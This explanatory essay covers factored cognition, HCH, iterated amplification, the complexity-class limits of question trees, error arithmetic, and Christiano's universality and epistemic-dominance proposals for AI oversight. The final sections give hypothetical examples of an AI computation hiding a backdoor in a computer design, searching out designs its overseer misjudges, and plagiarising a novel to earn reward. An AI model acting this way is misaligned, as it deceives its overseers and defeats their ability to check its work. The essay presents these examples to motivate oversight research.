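# Factored cognition: can people working in short sessions, joined into a tree, outperform every one of them?

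## What factored cognition is and what counts as superhuman

Factored cognition is a way of doing intellectual work in which many people each do a small, mostly independent piece of a problem without knowing the whole. This definition follows *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a non-profit that tried the method on people between 2018 and 2020. Interest in the idea comes mostly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some proposals in that field assume that a great many short contributions, by people or by models that imitate people, can add up to work that none of the contributors could have done alone. Researchers can test much of that assumption without AI.

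Ought's thought experiment begins with the questions you can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. In that time you can look up facts, calculate and weigh considerations, but you probably couldn't say what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like if the physics was new to you. Ought then supposes that during your 15 minutes you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and also experiences only 15 minutes, but runs so fast that you get its answer immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. In the next step each copy gets 100 copies of its own, and so on for as many rounds as you like.

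The result is a tree of questions and subquestions. Its branching factor is the number of subquestions each person asks (here 100), and its depth is the number of levels. A session is the fixed time one worker has, and only what the worker wrote down is kept afterward. Two levels of helpers make 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 sessions. At 15 minutes each, these take about 2,525 hours, or about fifteen months of full-time work for one person. Adding a third level makes 1,010,101 sessions, which take more than 250,000 hours, or over a century of full-time work. In general, a tree with branching factor b and d levels of helpers contains 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ sessions.

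These totals overstate what the tree can do. Ninety-nine in every hundred sessions are at the bottom, where workers have no helpers and know only what remains of the original question after two rounds of rewording. Higher up, anyone who uses all 100 helpers has nine seconds per helper to write the question and read the reply. Workers also remember nothing from one session to the next, while a single person who spent fifteen months on one problem would still remember in the tenth month much of what they had learned in the first.

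The factored cognition hypothesis, in its usual loose form, is that people can recursively split any cognitive task into self-contained, understandable subtasks, each of which one person can do in about ten minutes. A cognitive task here is one that produces an answer or a piece of information, such as a proof, an analysis of a dataset or a summary of a story. "Recursively" means that a worker who receives a subtask too large for ten minutes splits it again.

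Requiring subtasks to be "self-contained" is demanding. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone who has never seen the problem must be able to solve the subtasks, and need not even know that they involve physics. A worker might receive a differential equation with two boundary conditions and send back the solution, unaware that it describes heat flowing through a reactor wall. Ordinary division of labour rarely goes that far. Engineers who design an electric car's battery know that they are working on a car, and they can ask a colleague how much room the battery has.

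"Any" is also a strong word, and Ought asks more cautiously which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who started Ought, set out the project in the talk *Factored Cognition* (2018). In a later correction, he wrote that the term should refer to the research question of whether and how complex tasks break down into small, meaningful pieces. Even if the full hypothesis is false, a modest version could be true, in which many valuable tasks can be split this way and others cannot. The time limit also doesn't have to be exactly ten minutes, and Ought sometimes wrote of 15.

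In Stuhlmüller's design, each worker sees a "workspace" with a single question. The worker can answer it, write notes on a scratchpad, or ask subquestions, each of which goes to someone else. Every question comes with a budget that the worker can divide among the subquestions, so the budget controls the size of the tree. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. Because the sessions are short and the software records every action, no one can build up an unrecorded understanding of the problem. This makes the scheme attractive for training AI but hard for people, who normally solve difficult problems by building up that kind of understanding in their heads.

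### Humans consulting HCH

The theoretical ideal behind these trees is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has access to a machine. It answers any question by perfectly imitating what Hugh would answer if he had access to that same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. Christiano considered this the best way he had to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

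Rafael Harth, commenting on Christiano's post, observed that HCH is a family of schemes with two parameters, which human sits in the tree and how much time each copy has to think. Both matter a great deal. In an earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagined a similar arrangement with a few days for each question. He thought a four-year-old's verdict on political economy under this arrangement would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. An adult with only a few seconds per question would also do badly. But an adult with a few days knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the answer. Christiano thought there was a good chance that this puts the adult above some threshold that the child is below. He later developed the idea of such a threshold into what he called universality.

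The definition of HCH doesn't guarantee that the recursion ends. That depends on how Hugh handles his questions. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion could end, since if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh must do the same. If Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower of Hughs, none of whom does any work. A commenter called Vaniver described a more sensible policy, in which Hugh answers the questions he can and splits those that are too complicated for him. To prove a mathematical conjecture, for example, Hugh asks for proofs of three lemmas that together imply it. The copy who receives the first lemma asks for smaller lemmas, and so on until a copy sees a proof straight away and sends it up. A copy who gets nowhere can report that too. The policy is wasteful, since different branches may prove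 the same lemma thousands of times, but it looks as if it will terminate.

*Implementing our considered judgment* puts the same idea mathematically. Let J be any function from questions to answers, and let R[J] be the function that results when a person who can consult J answers the questions. J reflects the person's considered judgment if J = R[J], that is, if the person gives the same answers as J after consulting it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided J's answers can be random.

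To decide whether White wins from a chess position, for example, the person asks J about each position that White can reach in one move, and the copies who receive those questions do the same for Black. Anyone who receives a checkmate answers directly. By induction from the checkmates, J can be right about every position. But positions can recur in chess, so a chain of questions can lead back to its first question, and a wrong answer can then support itself. Christiano agreed in the comments on his later post that HCH has no unique definition when questions can lead back to themselves. Several solutions then satisfy the definition, and someone has to rule out the bad ones. A tree of real people avoids this problem because it has finite depth, so the workers at the bottom must answer without help.

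Nobody could build HCH itself, because it requires endless copies of one person, each frozen while the copies below finish their work. A developer could build a version in which a prediction algorithm replaces the copies and predicts what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. Christiano pointed out that such a system cannot be more capable than the algorithm inside it, and said he did not know whether to expect it to be as capable. Another variant, strong HCH, relaxes the limits on what workers can pass to one another.

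### Why alignment researchers want short sessions

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's plan, starts with a trade-off between two ways of training an AI system. Developers can reward the system when people like the consequences of its actions. The system may then discover strategies that no human knows, but it will optimise whatever stand-in for human wishes the developers specified, and even a stand-in that is almost right can be disastrous when fully optimised. Alternatively, developers can train the system to imitate people, which keeps it close to known human behaviour and therefore close to human ability. Cotra asks how anyone could build a system far more capable than the best humans if developers only know how to align narrow imitation of human behaviour.

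Imitation also needs many examples, and the longer each one takes to produce, the fewer a developer can collect. A million samples of ten minutes' work would take about 167,000 hours, which a hundred people could supply in about ten months. A million samples of ten years' work would take ten million working years, and the first would arrive after a decade. So a developer can hope to train a model to do what a person does in ten minutes, but would have to combine such models to do anything beyond that.

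Christiano's plan alternates two operations. Amplification makes a worker more capable by letting it consult copies of itself. Distillation then trains a model to produce the amplified group's answers in one step. Cotra compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program whose neural network proposes moves. A slow search runs the network many times to find better moves than the network could alone, and the network is then trained to predict the search's choice directly. In Christiano's plan, a person who decides what to delegate replaces the search algorithm.

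The loop starts with a model that imitates one person's session. A person who can call that model 100 times, once for each helper, gets the equivalent of 101 sessions, and a second model learns to give the resulting answers in a single call. A person who can call the second model 100 times gets the equivalent of 10,101 sessions, which is the whole two-level tree, from one human session and 100 calls. Each further round adds a level, and nobody ever runs the full tree. This assumes that each model faithfully reproduces the work it imitates. Stuhlmüller thought that this would take much better machine learning than existed in May 2018, and that even then it would almost certainly not work in some domains.

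*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out the plan more formally. Amplify^H(X) denotes a human H working with several copies of a model X, where the human chooses subquestions, the copies answer them, and the human composes the final answer. X starts by answering at random, so at first the human gets no help and X learns only what the human can answer alone. The human can then use X's simple answers to manage slightly harder questions, X learns to answer these as well, and the process continues. If all goes well, X comes to approximate the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of H. The method is intended for tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where a single person can neither do the work nor judge it.

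Their own trials covered five toy problems and used a hand-written algorithm in place of the human, so they don't show whether people can split real tasks. The system needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems.

The plan can fail because the tree is too weak to do anything useful, or because it is strong but no longer serves the intentions of the person at the top. Cotra lists separate conditions for alignment and capability. For alignment, neither amplification nor distillation may introduce aims that the person does not share. For capability, at least some people must be able to keep improving without limit, round after round, by delegating to assistants as intelligent as themselves. There is also a tradeoff between the two goals. Christiano wrote that the more guarded Hugh is, the more likely the system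 is to reflect his interests and the less it will be able to do.

One reader of Stuhlmüller's talk doubted that small steps help with alignment at all. If the distilled model learns only from the questions and final answers at the top of the tree, it never trains on the small, inspectable steps, and a group of experts working together in the normal way could have supplied the same data more cheaply. The reader allowed that this objection fails when the question is too hard for such a group. Factored cognition is then useful only if splitting the question makes an answer possible. That is a question of capability, which is mainly what the experiments with people test. Stuhlmüller himself later stressed that factored cognition is not an approach to alignment on its own.

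### Ought and the three standards

Ought was a small organisation with close ties to the theory it examined. Stuhlmüller came from cognitive science, with a doctorate from MIT and a postdoctoral post at Stanford. Ought listed him on its board with Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and Owain Evans, who worked on AI safety at Oxford. After its experiments with people, Ought moved on to language models. Its 2022 tutorial, the *Factored Cognition* primer, uses the word "recipes" for programs that describe how to break down a task. In September 2023 the board announced that Ought had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a new company that most of the staff had joined, and that it expected Ought to operate minimally for the next few years (Ought, 2023).

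In 2018 Stuhlmüller asked two questions about decomposition. The first was whether factored cognition can match the ability of a single person working over time, for essentially all important tasks. The second was whether, if it can, sufficiently large trees will outperform every other systematic way of solving problems. An easier question to settle first is whether a tree can outperform one of its own members working for one session. People who call a tree "superhuman", or say that it goes beyond any participant, may mean any of these comparisons.

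Suppose the task is to find out whether a witness contradicts herself anywhere in the 600-page transcript of a public inquiry, and a participant reads ten pages in a 15-minute session.

- The first standard is to go beyond what one participant can do in a session. One reader gets through a sixtieth of the transcript. Sixty readers who each report on ten pages, with one more person to compare their reports, will very likely do better.
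- The second standard is to go beyond what the same participant could do with unlimited time. Here the competitor reads all 600 pages, which takes about 15 hours, goes back to check, and remembers on page 580 an odd phrase from page 12.
- The third standard is to go beyond the best human experts. Now the competitor is a barrister who has cross-examined witnesses for thirty years and knows what an evasive answer looks like.

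Meeting the first standard takes little more than labour. The tree in the example uses 61 sessions against one, and 61 people can read more than one person can. The experimenter can also make the standard easier to meet by shortening the sessions. A five-minute limit makes the lone participant easier to beat, although it also weakens every worker in the tree. Success shows that the task can be split and that the pieces are still usable after being written down and handed on. Failure would be more informative, because a tree that cannot outperform one of its own members working for a quarter of an hour has no prospect of outperforming an expert at that task.

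The second standard removes the tree's advantage in hours and leaves only the effect of splitting the work. Splitting adds overhead, which is the extra time people spend writing questions, reading answers and working out what somebody else already understood. A tree may also gain from splitting, for instance when several people answer the same question and their mistakes cancel out. Kennaway doubted that there would be any gain for Hugh. He argued that even if the machine ran faster than Hugh, it would only give the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but sooner. Such a model would match the second standard without exceeding it, but it would still be very useful for the alignment plan, because it would have learned from short samples to do what a person does at length.

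Taken literally, "unlimited time" includes the years in which a participant could study law and become a barrister, which would make the second standard as hard to meet as the third, or even harder. In an experiment, it can only mean that a participant works alone on the task until they finish or give up. The two standards also overlap when the people in the tree are themselves the leading experts in a field, because a tree that meets the second standard then meets the third in that field.

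Ordinary participants cannot meet the third standard just by putting in more hours of the same work. The barrister took decades to learn to spot an evasive answer. No worker can learn that in one session, and whatever a worker does learn is lost when the 15 minutes end unless it fits into a written answer. A tree of lay readers would have to break the skill into explicit questions that a stranger can answer in a few minutes, or reach the answer without it. The sixty readers with ten pages each tried neither, so their success is almost no evidence of how the tree would compare with the barrister.

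## What a tree of short-lived workers can compute in principle

Researchers can study what the tree structure itself contributes by treating HCH as a model of computation, in which each worker follows a simple fixed procedure, and asking what the whole tree can compute. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) takes this approach to a related proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. It replaces the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input (n² steps for an input of n symbols, for example, but not 2ⁿ). The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that these algorithms can solve. If no worker alone can solve a problem outside P, then the tree's ability to solve anything harder must come from how the workers are connected.

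### Deciding a formula by splitting it

A quantified Boolean formula is a good test problem. It makes a statement about variables that can each be true or false, and begins with a phrase such as "there is" or "for every" for each variable. The task is to decide whether the whole formula is true. For example:

*There is an x such that for every y there is a z such that (x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z).*

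The last two brackets together require y and z to differ.

The worker at the top receives the whole formula. She writes out one version with x set to true and another with x set to false, and sends each to a helper. Because the formula begins with "there is", one true version is enough, so she combines the two replies with OR. Her helpers do the same for y, but "for every" needs both versions to be true, so they combine their replies with AND. The next four workers try both values of z and use OR again. The eight workers at the bottom have no variables left and simply check the brackets. The four workers who handle z get these replies:

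| x | y | Reply for z = true | Reply for z = false | Combined with OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | false |

The worker who has x = true receives two trues and reports true. The worker who has x = false receives a true and a false and reports false. The top worker needs only one true, so the formula is true. It would be false if z came before y, because no single z differs from both values of y.

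The tree uses 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 sessions. With 30 variables it would need 2,147,483,647 sessions, which at a minute each would take about 18,000 working years. But it would be only 30 levels deep, and no worker would do anything harder than fill in a value, check some brackets or combine two replies.

### Why polynomial depth gives PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of P, and complexity theorists expect it to include much harder problems. Irving and colleagues give the examples of perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting the primes with at most n binary digits.

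A tree can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE if its depth and the length of its messages are polynomial in the length of the original question. It can't solve more, because one computer with polynomial memory could simulate the whole tree. The computer would follow one branch to the bottom, record the reply, erase the notes it no longer needed and reuse the space for the next branch. At any moment, it would hold only the notes of the workers between the top and its current position. Even if the whole tree has exponentially many workers, only polynomially many are on that path, and each has polynomially long notes.

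The tree can also solve every PSPACE problem, because a polynomial-time procedure can turn any such problem into a quantified formula. Suppose a computer can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it ever answers yes, it does so within 2ᵐ steps, because otherwise it repeats a state and loops forever. So we need to decide whether it gets from its starting state to a "yes" state within 2ᵐ steps. It does if *there is* a halfway state such that, *for every* half of the run, the computer gets from the start of that half to its end within 2ᵐ⁻¹ steps. After m such halvings, only single steps remain, which are easy to check. The top worker writes out this formula, and the tree decides it as in the example.

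The extra power comes from depth that grows with the problem. If a tree always has two levels of helpers, and each worker asks polynomially many subquestions, the total number of sessions is polynomial. One polynomial-time procedure could do all the work, so the tree can't solve anything outside P.

The imitation argument also limits what the result shows about superhuman ability. A patient person with enough paper could replace the computer and work through the branches one after another. The tree therefore meets the first standard, computing more than one worker can in a session, but it can't compute more than that worker could with unlimited time. Its branches can run in parallel, though, and finish much sooner. Debate reaches the same class with a judge who follows only one path through the tree, and *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how few queries such a judge needs.

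### Trees with no limit on depth

Evan Hubinger applied this kind of analysis to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). His proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Each worker receives the machine's current state and the contents of its tape, carries out one step and passes the result to another worker. If the machine uses only polynomial memory, its tape is short enough to fit in a question, so HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE. However, the tree becomes a single chain of workers that may be exponentially long.

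HCH has no limit on depth, so it allows such a chain. A commenter on Hubinger's post sketched a proof that HCH can do more than this and solve everything in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. Hubinger agreed and gave a full version of the proof in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020). "Weak" HCH is the ordinary version, in which workers exchange only text they can read.

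A machine that runs for exponential time can fill a tape too long for any worker to read, so in this proof no worker receives the whole tape. Each worker gets a short question, such as "What state is the machine in after step i, and what symbol is it reading?" or "What symbol is j cells to the right of that position?" Each answer depends on at most three answers about step i − 1, and the answers for step 0 are part of the set-up. The numbers i and j can be exponentially large, but their digits fit in a short question. The tree can't solve problems outside EXP, because there are only exponentially many questions of that length, and a computer could fill in a table of all their answers in exponential time.

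If workers never reuse an answer, finding the machine's state after only 300 steps would take at least 2³⁰⁰ sessions, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of those sessions would repeat questions already answered. There are fewer than 91,000 different questions, so a system that stores its answers could finish the same job with one session per question.

### What pointers add

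A worker in weak HCH can't handle anything too long to read, even when the task is simple. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* points out that the tree can't sort a list of a million items if nobody can give the list to the first worker. Pointers solve this problem. A pointer is a short label that stands for material a worker can open or pass on unopened. In Ought's example, a worker puts square brackets around the numbers in "What is [300] * [5019]?", and the next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?" That worker can open #2 to find 5019, or ask someone else whether #1 equals 1 without opening #1. A book can be a chain of pointers, each opening to a short passage and a pointer to the rest.

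Christiano's strong HCH also has pointers to other workers, so a worker can continue an exchange. For example, a worker who has asked a helper for the size of an American football field can then ask the same helper, "What about a soccer field?", which makes sense only to someone who has seen the first question. In the ideal version, the helper is a copy whose state the system has saved. Nobody can save the state of a real person, so Ought proposed that a different person take over with the earlier worker's notes.

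Hubinger uses pointers to store the Turing machine's tape as a chain of cells, each with pointers to its neighbours, so a worker needs to see only the current cell and the tape no longer has to fit into a question. Strong HCH can then solve every decidable problem, meaning every yes-or-no problem that some program always answers correctly in a finite time. It can't solve undecidable problems. For instance, no program can determine for every program whether that program will eventually stop, and neither can a tree whose workers follow fixed procedures.

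Neither of these results depends on splitting a problem into parts. Ought observed that pointers also make *iteration* universal, meaning that a sequence of workers who each receive the previous worker's notes could run any program. The strongest theoretical result therefore gives no reason to prefer a tree of questions over such a sequence.

Hubinger's results also assume a perfectly trained model. One commenter objected that no physical machine can solve large problems outside P. If so, nobody can build the perfect model either, and a safety argument that assumes one doesn't automatically apply to real systems. Another commenter accepted most of this but thought it only meant that researchers need guarantees that hold for imperfect models. Irving and colleagues themselves called their complexity arguments "analogies only". They took the results as a sign that the model's capacity and training,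 rather than the human's ability to supervise, might limit what debate can achieve.

People also differ from polynomial-time procedures in that a procedure gets more time when its input is longer, while a session always lasts ten minutes. Nobody could copy a formula with 10,000 brackets in that time, let alone make two copies without a mistake. Pointers help here too, because a worker who hasn't read a long formula can still ask a helper to change it.

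### Two examples that automated a programming language

Pointers also let a system learn from very few human actions. If a worker decides what to do without opening a pointer, her decision can't have depended on what was behind it, so the software can reuse that decision for any contents. In Ought's example, a worker finds the length of a list. She asks whether the list is empty. If it is, she answers 0. If not, she asks for the list without its first item, asks for the length of that shorter list, and then asks for one plus the result. Once the software has recorded what she does in both cases, it can find the length of any list without her.

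To test how much such a tree could compute, Ought used Affable, a program for recursive question-answering that Derek Elkins wrote in Haskell. Elkins wanted to verify that a finite number of human actions could automate arbitrary computation. He used the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. For example, λx.x returns whatever it receives. It can still express any program.

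Elkins answered questions of the form "What does this expression evaluate to?" by following the rules of the CEK machine, a standard step-by-step method for evaluating such expressions. He did this for two examples:

- (λx.x)(λy.y), which applies the function that returns its input to another function, and gives λy.y.
- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), which takes two inputs and returns the first, and gives λw.w.

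After these two examples, Affable could evaluate every later expression without human help, including programs that loop forever and exponentiation with numbers written as functions. Two examples can be enough because the language has only three kinds of expression (variables, functions, and functions applied to inputs), and pointers hide everything else. Elkins checked the result by having Affable display what it had recorded as code.

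The test confirms the theory in working software, but Elkins already knew the complete rules of the CEK machine, so answering the questions was a way of programming. Someone reading a novel or assessing a business plan has no such list of rules, and most of her decisions depend on material she has to open and read.

### The arithmetic of error

All of these results assume that workers never make mistakes. Suppose instead that each worker gets a step wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, and that one wrong step ruins the final answer. The chance of getting all 100 steps right in a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the 10,101 sessions in Ought's two-level tree, the chance is about 10⁻⁴⁴.

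Ensembling improves these odds. If three independent workers do each step and the majority decides, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about one in 3,400. All 100 steps now succeed 97% of the time. Larger trees need larger groups, but not much larger. With 10,101 steps, groups of three give a success rate of only 5%, groups of five give 91%, and groups of seven give 99.7%. (This treats a vote as correct whenever most of the workers are, and ignores the time it takes to count votes.)

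Some trees tolerate mistakes without voting. In the three-variable example, no mistake below the worker who has x = false can change the final answer, because the x = true branch is enough to make the formula true. But if the worker who checks x = true, y = true, z = false wrongly replies false, no other branch corrects the mistake, and the final answer is wrong. The 37% figure fits a chain of workers who simulate a Turing machine better than it fits this tree, because each step of the chain depends on the one before.

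The more serious problem is that people often make the same mistakes. Suppose that the 1% error rate comes entirely from questions whose wording misleads everyone. Three workers then all fail together 1% of the time, so the chance that 100 steps all succeed remains 37%, as it would with a thousand workers per step. Even if only a tenth of the errors are of this kind, the chance for 100 steps can't rise above about 90%, however large the groups. For 10,101 steps, the limit is about one in 25,000. Voting can also increase errors. If 60% of people get a question wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong about 65% of the time.

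HCH is especially vulnerable to shared errors because its workers are copies of the same person. A question that misleads Hugh will mislead every copy of him, unless the copies receive it in different words or approach it differently. Members of real groups vary more, but they may still share a language, an education and a set of instructions. Only measurement can show how often voters' errors coincide, whether the voters are human judges or AI models.

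Majority voting also requires workers to recognise when two answers agree. This is easy when the answers are "true" or "17", but two good summaries of the same chapter may share hardly a sentence. Someone then has to judge whether they say the same thing, and that person can be wrong too. Ought recognised the general problem when it wrote that "we need to amplify reliability along with capability". It suggested letting workers return to earlier answers and improve them, but didn't explain how this would correct errors.

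### People as transistors

Critics object that results of this kind are too easy to obtain. If each worker receives two binary digits and replies 0 when both are 1, and 1 otherwise, the worker is computing NAND, an operation that is enough to build any digital circuit. Five such workers can add two binary digits. With enough workers, none of whom would need to know what chess is, the tree could run a chess program or even an advanced AI system.

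The idea that people can compute by rote is also very old. Copeland and Shagrir explain in *The Church-Turing Thesis* that when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing wrote about computation in 1936, they meant computation by humans. Turing's machine was a model of a clerk who follows rules with pencil and paper. It is therefore unsurprising that many people working in short sessions with good notes can do the same.

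If someone outside the tree writes the chess program, the tree plays well because of the program. The workers could instead search for a solution themselves, and in principle this would often succeed. To find a mathematical proof, they could write down every possible text of 1,000 characters and check each one, which requires only that they know the rules of logic. But with an alphabet of 50 characters there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ such texts, so the tree can succeed in a feasible number of sessions only if someone in it knows which approaches are worth trying. The complexity results assume nothing about that kind of judgment, so they can't show that a tree would have it.

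Running a program by rote also defeats the purpose of having people in the tree. Christiano wanted human judgment to guide every step, so that the system would keep serving the person at the top. A worker who sees only two binary digits has nothing to judge, so a tree can have all the computing power in these proofs while nobody in it understands what it is doing. Ought considered giving workers a command that turns the record of the whole tree into something they can inspect through pointers. A worker could then ask, for example, whether any part of the tree had searched through more than a million possibilities. Ought expected this to be difficult, because each worker would still see only a small part of the record. Workers might need to be good at solving large problems in small pieces before they could check how they were doing it.

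## The argument that such a tree could match any reasoning

Workers who follow rules by rote can compute almost anything, but all the judgment comes from whoever wrote the rules. Christiano conjectures that workers who think for themselves, if they are above some level of ability and consult one another in short sessions, could come to understand whatever any other process of reasoning could discover. He calls this property universality. A universal question-answering system has, in effect, all the knowledge contained in any simpler computation. If no group of people can be universal, some ways of reasoning work well but will always be beyond human understanding.

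### The threshold

Christiano illustrates a single step of amplification with a helper who doesn't know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. You can still get an answer by asking how people measure solubility, and then how much of each dissolves in a litre. The helper answers 360 grams of salt and two kilograms of sugar, so sugar is more than five times as soluble. Together you have answered a question the helper couldn't answer alone. A new worker as good as the two of you together could then help with harder questions, and so on.

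The threshold hypothesis is that this process gets stuck if the workers are below some level of ability, but can continue without limit if they are above it. Computers have a similar threshold: once a machine can run any program, better hardware only makes it faster. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, reports that Christiano puts chimpanzees below the threshold and most humans who exceed some level of intelligence above it. Zhu's reason is that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones.

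Zhu illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. Suppose also that anyone can achieve in 100 years what a person 20 IQ points above them achieves in one. Going from 180 down to 120 takes three such steps, so someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years.

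A tree needs few levels to supply that much time. At 2,000 working hours a year, two billion years is 24 trillion ten-minute sessions. A tree with a branching factor of 100 exceeds that number with seven levels of helpers, and in Christiano's plan each round of training adds a level.

The calculation depends on 100 years always being enough. If people with an IQ of 140 can never reach some idea that people with an IQ of 160 can, two billion years are no better than two thousand. The example therefore shows what the hypothesis implies but gives little reason to believe it. Zhu points out that people with IQs under 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. But those people spent years learning what others had discovered, which no worker in a tree can do.

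Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher, argued this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined a neural network that plays Go and whose moves improve the longer it runs, up to a limit. Training a second network to predict the moves the first would choose after a long run reaches that limit sooner but doesn't exceed it. He also doubted that workers with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

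Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expected even people with little time each to converge eventually on good enough answers. In effect, he conceded that a tree can't exceed the second standard, and bet that the second standard is higher than the third. He hoped to settle the disagreement by finding and trying simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

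### What could stop a tree from improving

Christiano calls a barrier to further improvement an obstruction. Formally, an obstruction divides all possible workers into a lower and an upper group, such that amplifying a worker from the lower group never produces one as good as any in the upper group. To find an obstruction, researchers would have to identify something that no number of copies of a worker can do together.

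He gives an artificial example in which Hugh's brain contains a table of random entries, one for every possible string of ones and zeros. To learn an entry, you have to read its string to Hugh at one digit per second, so he can hear at most 600 digits in a ten-minute session. A single Hugh with eleven minutes could find the entry for a string of 601 digits, but no number of Hughs with ten minutes each could, because the entries for shorter strings give no information about it.

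How much this matters depends on what the table is for. If the entries are random digits, nobody needs them. Christiano thought it would be tolerable to lose a table of the details of Hugh's values, because a system can be safe and useful if it knows a few basic things, such as that people don't want anything terrible to happen and want to stay in control. Losing a table that helps Hugh predict the world would be worrying, because a rival system with that information could outcompete the tree. Human intuition and years of study might pose the same problem.

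Christiano thought the most interesting obstruction to study with people was a concept slightly too complicated for any one worker to understand in a session. A commenter pointed out that comparing workers is also difficult, because a worker who is worse alone may be better after amplification. For instance, someone who gives brilliant answers without explaining them might be less useful to a tree than a slower colleague who writes down every step.

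### A definition of universality

Christiano proposed a more precise definition in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). It compares a question-answering system A, such as a tree of people, with a computation C, which could be a chess program, an image classifier or the training of a neural network. He called the property "ascription universality" because the definition depends on ascribing beliefs to A and C.

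You can find out what A believes by asking it, but C might be a chess program that can't answer questions about its beliefs, or a program that answers dishonestly. So Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring beliefs from what C does. If a chess program gives up a knight to save a pawn, you can assume it is trying to win and infer that it considers the pawn worth more in that position. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number weren't prime, you can say it knows the number is prime. A has to compete with the beliefs that every reasonable method ascribes to C.

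Christiano doesn't define "reasonable", and considered this the most informal part of his definition. His guiding idea is that the method of ascribing beliefs mustn't do the hard work itself. A program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know that 113,327 is prime, even though its answer is right. One commenter objected that outputs alone can never settle what an imperfect reasoner believes, so the interpreter decides it. Christiano, replying to a similar worry, said he didn't assume there was a fact of the matter about what a reasoner believes. Fanciful interpretations do no harm, because the beliefs they ascribe are hard to compete with only if C did real work to make them accurate.

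The next step is to say when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. It would be too demanding to require A to be more accurate than C about everything, because true information can make someone's beliefs less accurate. If you learn that an innocent man owned the murder weapon, you become more suspicious of him. Christiano instead takes the point of view of an observer, who could be you. Let E stand for your expectations, E¹ for A's and E² for those you ascribe to C. Then A *epistemically dominates* C, from your point of view, if

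E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

for every quantity X that can't be infinitely large and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever you learn about A's and C's beliefs, your own estimate of X is the one you expect A to have.

For example, let X be 1 if a new computer has a hidden backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. You learn that A puts the chance of a backdoor at 2%, while C's behaviour suggests that C puts it at 95%. If A dominates C, your estimate is 2%, because you trust A to have taken into account whatever C based its estimate on. If C's opinion raises your estimate to 60%, A doesn't dominate C, because you think C may know something that A doesn't.

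No fixed system can dominate every computation, because some larger computation always contains more knowledge. Christiano therefore lets A grow with C, and writes A[C] for the version paired with C. The family A[·] is universal if A[C] dominates C for every computation C. He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. He hoped, for instance, that a certain idealised tree with a budget of k × n would dominate any such tree with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. In the version closest to practice, A can also examine C, perhaps by reading a record of everything C did.

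### Why oversight needs dominance

Christiano gives the example of a computation, C, that proposes a design for a computer and hides a backdoor in it. If C put the backdoor there because it would work, you can reasonably say C believes that a certain signal will give an outsider control of the machine. You would take that belief seriously if you learned of it. So if A dominates C, A must already have taken it into account, and will warn you when you ask whether the design is safe.

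This guarantee covers only what C knows. If the design also has an accidental flaw that C hasn't noticed, A may miss it too. C can also succeed by luck, if it relies on an assumption that A considers silly but turns out to be true. Dominance rules out any advantage of C over A that you could predict.

A high score on a test doesn't rule this out. Suppose A judges 999 out of 1,000 ordinary designs correctly. If C can search through a million designs, it will find about a thousand that A misjudges, and it can submit the most harmful of them. By searching, C has learned something about A's weaknesses that A doesn't know. Christiano's answer is to treat the whole search as part of C, so A has to know whatever C learned from it.

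A developer could then use A to train C. Suppose A rewards each of C's actions according to how good A expects its results to be. If C chooses action 1 over action 2 because the reward is higher, A must expect action 1 to turn out better. If A dominates C from your point of view, you should expect the same, even if you understand neither action. The argument fails without dominance. For example, a system that is supposed to write an original novel might copy an obscure one, and an overseer who didn't know where the text came from would reward the plagiarism.

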